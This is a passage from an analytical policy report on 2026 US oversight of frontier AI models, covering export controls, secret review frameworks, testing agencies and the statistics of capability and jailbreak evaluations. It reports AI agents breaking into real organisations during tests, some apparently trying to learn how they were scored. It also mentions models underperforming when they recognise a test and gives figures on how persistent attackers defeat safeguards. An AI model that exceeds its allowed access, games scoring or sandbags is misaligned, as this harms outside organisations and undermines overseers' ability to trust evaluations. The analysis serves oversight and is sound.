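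Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. According to Spencer Fane, he could do so "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The detailed terms are secret, and the letter does not give Anthropic a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing four weeks earlier, but a company that can lose its main product in an afternoon will probably treat the government's voluntary requests as more or less compulsory. In June, a person familiar with the matter had described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

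### Whether the action was political

Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March (Just Security gives the month as February) after their dispute over contract terms. Herrera and Nolan report that no US business had received that label before. The designation kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In October 2025, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win regulations that would favour it.

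Just Security mentions speculation that this history explains why only Anthropic received such an order. The 90-minute deadline and the lack of stated facts fit that view, as does Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same things. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick addressed the 30 June letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, whom the administration had criticised. This suggests that personal relations mattered, but it is weak evidence about why the government imposed the controls.

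Other facts are hard to reconcile with revenge as the motive. The alarm came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. (Axios does not name the other companies that called, so some of them may have been competitors.) Jassy took his warning to Bessent, who had helped to repair Anthropic's relations with the White House in April. According to Anthropic's side, the government also knew about the release beforehand and let it go ahead, although an administration looking for a pretext could have objected then. The government lifted the controls within three weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but by then it had seen the government impose controls on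 a company that refused.

The security agencies also had a grievance unrelated to the Pentagon contract. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

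If that report is right, Amazon's finding triggered the controls but was not the main reason for them. The report would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5 and every foreign person, which the bypass alone does not. An agency that had just found an unwelcome name on a partner list would want to control who got the model, and export licensing allows it to do so.

Political hostility and an honest estimate of risk are also difficult to separate, because an agency has to rely on what a developer tells it. Anthropic said that the bypass was minor. That would have reassured an official who trusted the company, but one who remembered the extra 50 names and the Pentagon dispute might have estimated a higher risk from the same report, without wanting to punish anyone. Most likely, officials had a real security worry, and bad relations made their response faster and broader than it needed to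 be. The government could have weakened the suspicion of revenge by publishing the standard it had applied and the results of other companies' models against it, as Liccardo and his colleagues had asked.

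## Summer and autumn 2026: unpublished test results and White House control

On 10 June 2026, two days before the export controls on Anthropic's models, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Over the next six months, the White House kept private its new framework for reviewing models and moved to put CAISI's staff under its own officials. Meanwhile, AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into real organisations during tests, a danger the government had mostly not planned for.

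### The halt to CAISI's reports

The officials behind the halt included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The halt was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of the *Journal*'s article. CAISI kept testing models for the government. The White House had also told it to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

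The people who described the halt to the *Journal* mostly talked about who should run the tests. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Some resented the executive order because they thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Nobody in the article pointed to a published result that had helped an attacker. The evidence for a contest over control is stronger than the evidence for a security reason, though officials may have had an undisclosed one.

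OpenAI supported CAISI and asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The company had reason to prefer this civilian body, which tests its products, to security agencies. They had worked together for nearly two years, and security agencies might be quicker to call a model dangerous and delay its release.

The halt had at least one apparent exception. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and findings from the test are public. Kimi K3 probably came out after the halt began, since Anthropic was still using the older Kimi K2.7 for comparison in June. If so, outsiders could read about the dangers of a Chinese model while CAISI's results on new American models stayed private.

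### The August framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but did not describe the framework's contents. The White House briefed companies on 4 August.

What outsiders know about the contents comes mainly from the press. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays reporting by Axios, describes what people expected it to contain:

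- a procedure for developers and the government to establish whether a model is covered
- standards for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property
- government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release
- a way to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access

The White House planned to share the coverage criteria and testing method only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish material just because it was unclassified. This weakens the most obvious defence of the secrecy, which is that the law requires it, because at least part of the framework is apparently unclassified.

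It is unclear who had read the framework before the briefing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the companies saw only an early or partial draft. Semafor also noted that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

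Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Leaving these developers out is strange if the aim is to reduce risk, because review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward.

The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). No one seems to have reported its publication by early December. Conner asks which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because UK AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer provides it.

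### Whether a voluntary review is a licence

A licence, in the ordinary legal sense, is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, and Executive Order 14409 did not create one. Just Security argued in June that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress, and that the courts would immediately stop any attempt. The first claim is probably right. The second is less reassuring, because the Commerce Department used export law instead and withdrew its controls before a court had ruled on them. Even if a company won its case a year later, it would already have missed its planned launch.

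OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" that the government had asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. In the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner notes that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad release. He argues that what happened to Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

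Some commentators on the right agree with Conner, whose think tank is on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was really a mandatory approval scheme from the start, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", with the government intervening case by case without spelling out rules.

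If a developer refused a request and released its model without penalty, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary, but no such case seems to have arisen since June. OpenAI may have cooperated partly because it shared the concern, so its compliance doesn't prove coercion. But officials have shown that they can take a model offline within hours, and they have not promised to take no action against a company that declines the review. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes how a cautious developer would have to treat the scheme, though the law does not require a license.

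Conner worries mainly about abuse. He writes that because the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, it could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, and he accepts that the controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

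On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make the review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and they generally could not release a model without following the agency's recommendations. The review could last 30 days and be extended once by another 30. It would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, filling the gap the June order left in biology.

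This open licensing system might protect developers better than the voluntary one, because a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that under the present scheme, outsiders don't know when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out.

### Breaches with no malicious user

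After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the research group METR investigated. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links these breaches to tougher enforcement by some federal agencies, including a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several leading AI companies.

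In these cases, developers failed to control their own systems. Nobody had asked the agents to attack real companies. Measures against misuse are designed to stop people with bad intentions. Refusals and classifiers screen users' requests, vetting keeps out suspicious customers, and export controls keep out foreigners. These measures do little when the developer itself is running the model, often with its refusals reduced to measure its full ability. A review shortly before release can also come too late, because the developer may already have run the model in thousands of tests.

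In the formula expected harm = N × P × h, N is normally the number of times attackers try, but for a failure of control it is the number of times the developer runs the model. If one run in 10,000 ends in a breach (an invented rate), a developer that makes 100,000 runs should expect about ten breaches, even if all its staff and customers are honest. Restricting access to trusted partners would not prevent any of these breaches. A government that tests models with their safeguards removed takes on some of the same risk.

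Better testing would help, but the methods are immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. In his example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. An agent that found the right answer by breaking into somebody's server would also pass this kind of test.

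LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies are not enough. One of its directors, Mackenzie Arnold, wants mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. These measures would be better suited to failures of control than a list of approved customers, though they mostly help after something has gone wrong.

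### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called self-policing.

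Each company agreed to four layers of checks. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack or unexpectedly enter systems. Second, an internal team verifies that the monitoring works. Third, outside auditors check it independently. Fourth, a committee of independent directors reviews the audits and makes sure that problems are fixed. The first layer directly addresses the summer's breaches, which the June order did not.

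But the Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and neither law firm's summary includes a limit on how much risk a company may accept. An auditor could report that an alarm fails one time in five but would have no common standard for deciding whether that is too often. The European code of practice has a similar weakness, although it requires each developer to write down how much risk they consider acceptable.

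At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to have met by then.

Trump had meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, according to press reports in mid-October, gives the group 120 days to report to the president, which puts the deadline in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists biosecurity, the water supply, finance, energy and transport among the group's subjects. The group's report is also to cover standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive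 regulation. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

At its first meeting, in October, the task force decided to commission the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to review cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force would also develop ways for companies to warn the government about incidents, but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

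The review returns biology to the White House's public plans after the June orders left it out. That is an improvement, though a report by advisers falls far short of the classified biological tests that Memorandum 25 had called for. The inclusion of "model control" also suggests that officials had noticed the difference between a model that criminals misuse and one its developer can't contain.

### CAISSI's independence and budget

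In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The change had apparently begun about six months earlier, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

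On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

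Both outcomes are possible. The centre was never as independent as a court or an audit agency. A cabinet secretary could always give it orders, and Lutnick had used its work on DeepSeek to boast that American AI dominates. However, an informal arrangement is worse than a formal one in one respect, because if the White House asks for a change to a finding, there may be no record of who asked or why.

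Money and staff are more immediate problems. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic offered its Project Glasswing partners ten times that amount in free use of one model. The White House pushed out one director in April within days of his appointment, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since done both jobs. With those resources, the centre would struggle to measure a dangerous ability precisely even if nobody interfered. Whatever its risk tolerance, an agency with imprecise tests must either restrict some harmless models or let some dangerous ones through.

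### The argument over secrecy

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results private. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use, which jailbreak worked and which kinds of system a model can already break into. Evaluators may also draw on intelligence about hostile groups, and publishing the test might reveal what the agencies know about them. A developer that knows the test problems can train its model to do badly on them and avoid a review.

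These reasons apply more to the details of a test than to its outcome. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it published the number of successful runs, the average number of steps completed and the defences that its simulated network lacked. An attacker would have learned little from this beyond what Anthropic had already announced, but outsiders could use it to judge how strong the evidence was. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, but the public has only Anthropic's paraphrase of the testers' views.

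The comparison is slightly unfair to the Americans. UK AISI cannot order an American company to withdraw a model, so its results don't reveal when anyone would act. Its American counterpart works alongside officials who can. Publishing the American centre's scores together with the government's decisions would gradually reveal the threshold for action, and a developer might then aim just below it.

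Even so, people who follow public rules nearly always know what the limits are. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She points out that export rules have long set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The analogy is imperfect because an exporter can count the bits in a key, but a developer can't apply a 70% limit on a secret hacking test it has never seen. De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, together with a rough public screen such as computing power. She admits that computing power is a poor measure of danger, so a developer would get some warning but not certainty.

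She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures seem unlikely to help an attacker. The Federal Reserve takes a similar approach to its stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a recession. It has long published each bank's results but kept much of the modelling private, to stop banks from tailoring their business to the test.

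Delay can solve part of the problem too. GAO tested four chatbots in May 2026 and published its findings in November. By then, the companies said they had improved their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests*. At least one of the most alarming examples did not identify the chatbot.

Officials could commit to a threshold without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the threshold and the date, as Anthropic did for unpatched software flaws. They would have to add some random text before hashing, since otherwise anyone could find the threshold by hashing every number from 0 to 100. A judge or a congressional committee could later check that nobody had moved the threshold for a particular company.

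Without something of this kind, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply a reasonable threshold to one developer and ignore it for another. The problem is worse if officials publish only good news. On 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but if the government reassures the public about some dangers and says nothing about others, people will start to treat its silence as a warning.

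Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and of the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, show a wider change in which the administration presents model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and discretion. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Security officials did gain influence, but that did not consistently make the government stricter.

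### The lead over China

The same officials also wanted American companies to stay ahead of China. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* quotes Trump as saying, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead." Clayton described his task as keeping the country in front and putting the interests of the American people first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for more attention to security in the spring, called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist. (He could consistently worry about attacks on banks and doubt that AI will end civilisation.)

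This aim can lead a government to release a model it would otherwise hold back, even if its tolerance for risk hasn't changed. The hypothetical state in the earlier table gained $2 billion from releasing a model and faced an expected loss of $10 billion. If its officials decide that keeping the lead is worth another $9 billion, the benefit rises to $11 billion, which exceeds the expected loss, and they should allow the release. If they think a Chinese company will soon offer attackers the same help anyway, the expected loss from the American release also falls.

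Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) criticizes the June restrictions for threatening to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. This argument is stronger for long delays than for short ones. Approval for GPT-5.6 took 12 days, and Chinese developers are unlikely to have gained much ground in that time. But a developer that cannot predict the next delay may postpone investment or release a weaker product, and those effects are much harder to measure.

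The argument also depends on the kind of danger. A lead over China is worth less if American AI agents keep breaking into American companies, because faster development then causes more of the harm that security officials are supposed to prevent. The 2026 breaches therefore give even officials who care mainly about competition a reason to slow some work.

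## What a low risk tolerance requires of an evaluation

Several of the disputes in 2026 were about test results that could not have settled them. A tester can find out which of two models is better at hacking by giving both the same fifty problems and comparing their average scores. But an agency that will accept only a tiny chance of a catastrophe needs to know how much help a determined attacker could get from a model, and how confident it can be that the attacker could not get more. The lower the tolerance, the more such a test costs and the more often it ends without a clear answer.

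### Testing for the most a model can do

An agency with a low risk tolerance needs to measure what a model could do for the attacker it fears, who will be patient and may be skilled, whereas a customer cares how well the model works in ordinary use with its safeguards on. The agency's testers therefore have to reduce or remove the safeguards, give the model the software tools an attacker would have, and allow plenty of computing power. They will also underestimate the model unless they are good at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by improving its instructions, letting it check its own work or training it further on similar tasks.

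A low average success rate can also mislead. If a model writes a working exploit in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, an attacker who runs it 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one working exploit (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), and can find out which one works by trying them. This advantage is smaller in biology, where checking 60 suggestions means doing laboratory work on each. A best-of-many score is therefore appropriate for most cyber tests, while in biology the quality of a typical answer matters more.

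Even a skilled tester's result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody may later think of a better method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls its account of the methods a snapshot because the science is advancing so rapidly. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

One useful check is to repeat a test with more computing power each time. If the success rate goes from 20% to 31% to 32% (invented figures), it is probably levelling off. If it goes from 20% to 30% to 40%, there is no sign of a ceiling. UK AISI was in roughly the second position in April, when Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit on its runs. A cautious agency should then pay for longer runs or add a margin to the result. (More computing power doesn't help if the model recognises that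 it is in a test and underperforms for that reason.)

Testers should also measure ability and safeguards separately. Suppose one product has no safeguards and a weak model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Another has a strong model that completes the task in 60% of attempts, but its safeguards let through only 8% of requests. Testing both as an ordinary user would give nearly the same success rates, 5% and 4.8% (0.6 × 0.08). If someone then steals the second model or publishes a universal jailbreak for it, its success rate rises towards 60%, while the first product's stays at 5%.

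Ackerman and colleagues similarly distinguish testing the basic model from testing the version the public will use. Developers usually start with the basic model, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes. The GAO audit of four chatbots tested finished products, so it measured the models and their safeguards together and can't show how much the models would help someone who had removed the safeguards.

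### Showing that a model cannot do something

One success can be enough to show that a model is able to do something dangerous. Showing that it can't takes many failures, and the number depends on the tolerance. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

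upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero successes in 60 runs therefore leaves an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate. With 300 runs the bound is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. An agency that lowers its limit tenfold needs ten times as many runs. This may be practical when a run takes an hour of computing, but not when it takes a person weeks of laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 77 novices used AI models, and even if none of them had finished, the upper bound would have been nearly 4%.

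With one success, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a tester needs roughly 475 runs instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

A strict test will also fail some models that meet the limit. Suppose an agency has a limit of 0.1% and clears a model only if it never succeeds in 3,000 runs. A model with a true success rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail that test 78% of the time. The agency could avoid many of these mistakes by doing far more runs and allowing a few successes, but that would make the test even more expensive.

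The arithmetic also understates the upper bound when the runs are not independent. If a tester tries ten tasks 30 times each, and the model either can or cannot do a given task, the 300 runs provide little more information than ten. If the model fails all ten tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is 26%.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran a test of this kind in July 2026. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

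By the formula, no successes in 1,500 attacks gives an upper bound of 0.2%. But this bounds the success rate only for attacks chosen as FAR.AI chose them, and the choice matters greatly. On Grok 4.5, random attacks produced only 63 of the universal jailbreaks, and the much smaller expert-guided set produced the other 385. All the attacks used publicly documented techniques, so an attacker with a new technique could do better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with cyberattacks under a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with FAR.AI's result.

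Even a very long record of failed attacks can quickly stop being reassuring. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that in January, Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. Taken at face value, that gives an upper bound of one in 66,000 on the chance that an attempt succeeds. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also found a jailbreak for Anthropic's own Fable 5 in single-message conversations within hours, although Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal one for that model. An agency with a low risk tolerance has to keep testing after release, because a bound applies only to the methods people have tried so far.

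### When an attacker can keep trying

An attacker who keeps trying could get past GPT-6 Astra's refusals, and can get past even a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Published scores lead to similar results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in 50 would be about 95% for Neon and 51% for Astra. Neon's chance of a break is about four times Astra's for one attempt, but less than twice Astra's over 50. The real figures are probably different, but iAfrica's *New Independent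 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

Account bans can lower these figures a lot. Suppose the company bans an account after 10% of blocked attempts (an invented rate). An attacker with one account and a 99% filter to beat then gets through before being caught only about 9% of the time, however many attempts they had planned:

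0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

With 20 accounts, the chance is back up to 85%. The value of bans therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account, and a company might gain more from checking its customers' identities than from improving its filter.

Staff often review conversations only afterwards, so monitoring does little to stop the first harmful answer. But an attack that needs dozens of answers over several weeks gives staff time to notice it. The 63% figure is therefore most relevant to attacks where a single answer is enough.

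Correlation between attempts can raise or lower an attacker's chance of success. If a filter misses one in ten harmful requests on certain topics, which make up 10% of all harmful requests, and none on other topics, it blocks 99% on average. An attacker who repeats a request 100 times will almost certainly succeed if it is on one of the weak topics and will always fail otherwise, so their chance is about 10%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. But if someone finds the weak topics and tells other attackers, each of them starts with a 10% chance per attempt. Attackers who learn from each refusal will also do better than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

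Because of these complications, the cost of breaking a safeguard may be more useful than a success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's results in this form. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI spent over $14,200 on each of the other two models without finding one. Withstanding $14,200 of testing might be enough for a company worried about casual attackers, but not for an agency worried about a foreign intelligence service.

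### What stricter filters cost

Filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. If a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will catch 990 malicious requests and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a hundred will be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers it, which is a small loss for an innocent user. Banning every user who triggers the filter would be indefensible. If the two filters made unrelated mistakes, adding a second one with the same error rates would leave about 980 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, few enough for staff to read. But their mistakes would probably overlap, because a security professional's legitimate question is likely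 to trigger both.

Tolerating fewer missed attacks means accepting more false alarms. Suppose that to catch 99.9% of malicious requests instead of 99%, the company has to flag 5% of harmless ones instead of 1% (invented figures again). It catches nine more malicious requests and causes about 400,000 more false alarms, or roughly 44,000 for each extra catch. That could be worthwhile for preventing help with a biological weapon. It is less worthwhile in cybersecurity, where many of the false alarms would interrupt defenders.

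In practice, filters have made both kinds of mistake. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that Anthropic's early classifiers, tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025, increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 more refusals per 10 million requests. Kumari's *Explained* reports that in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the attackers' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

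For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. It sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block the first two groups and also blocks much of the third. The second group includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Anthropic says it will block this work until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

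An evaluation that contains only harmful requests can't show these costs, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Results from a test with both kinds of request still need careful interpretation. If half of the requests are harmful, and a filter misclassifies 1% of each kind, 99% of the requests it flags will be harmful, compared with 1% in the service described above.

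### What to compare the model with

Uplift is a difference between two results, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the model. Suppose testers find that 12% of novices complete a dangerous task with a new model, and an agency restricts any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model, as a multiple | Decision |
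|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor the internet | 1% | 12 | Restrict |
| The internet without AI | 5% | 2.4 | Restrict |
| The best open-weight model | 8% | 1.5 | Allow |
| The best model already released, open or closed | 10% | 1.2 | Allow |

The agency can reverse its decision by choosing a different row, even with the same data and tolerance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from harmonising their practices. A common baseline would make companies easier to compare, but it could still be wrong for a particular decision.

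The baseline can also change on its own. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. An attacker gains nothing from a model finding it today, because every security scanner already detects it.

More recently, someone comparing Mythos with open-weight models would have found a large added danger before GLM-5.3 came out and a much smaller one afterwards, although Mythos had not changed. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of it. GLM-5.3 built a complete Chrome exploit in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On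 a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other popular open-weight models scored 0%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran these tests itself, but it cites a CAISI report with a similar finding.

An open-weight baseline normally only rises, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A baseline of all released models can also fall, because a company or government can withdraw a closed model, as happened for 18 days in June.

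The right baseline depends on the decision. An agency considering whether to restrict one model should compare it with what attackers would use instead, which means open-weight models without safeguards and closed models with them. An agency deciding how quickly hospitals must repair their networks should compare the present danger with the danger in a world without AI, because an attack harms a hospital just as much if several models could have helped the attacker.

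Fable 5's safeguards use other widely available models as a baseline. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that those models can't find, but wants to let it find the ones they can. Under this policy, Fable 5 should answer more questions each time a competitor releases a better model, so the policy limits marginal risk but not total risk.

### From scores to probabilities of harm

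Even with an agreed baseline, a test score is not a probability of harm. In May the later version of Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. To turn that into an expected number of attacks, an agency would have to estimate how many groups would try, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and how many real targets are as weakly defended as the simulation. Here are two sets of invented estimates, with each group attacking once a year:

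| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try | 20 | 200 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Share of targets as weak as the simulation | 5% | 30% |
| Success rate against such targets | 60% | 60% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.06 | 18 |

The optimist expects one successful attack about every 17 years and the pessimist expects 18 a year, a 300-fold difference, although they agree about the test. The test result is also uncertain, since 6 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, but that range spans only about a factor of three. In this example, the agency would learn more from intelligence about the groups, or from a survey of how well networks are defended, than from another thousand runs of the model.

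A classified benchmark like the one Executive Order 14409 requires doesn't avoid this problem. It may use better information about how attackers work, but somebody still has to supply the other rows of the table. Existing biological benchmarks have similar gaps. According to Ackerman and colleagues, they don't account for differences in attackers' ability.

Software security uses separate systems to rate a flaw's severity and its likelihood of exploitation. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. A severe flaw may have a low probability of exploitation if few attackers are interested in it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes CVSS as the explicit model for the scale that Anthropic proposed after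 the export controls, so that scale is best read as a measure of severity too.

### The jailbreak severity framework

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early version of the scale that it had begun drafting with Amazon and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step up represents a problem several times more serious. Anthropic bases the rating on four scores:

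- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other models.
- Breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

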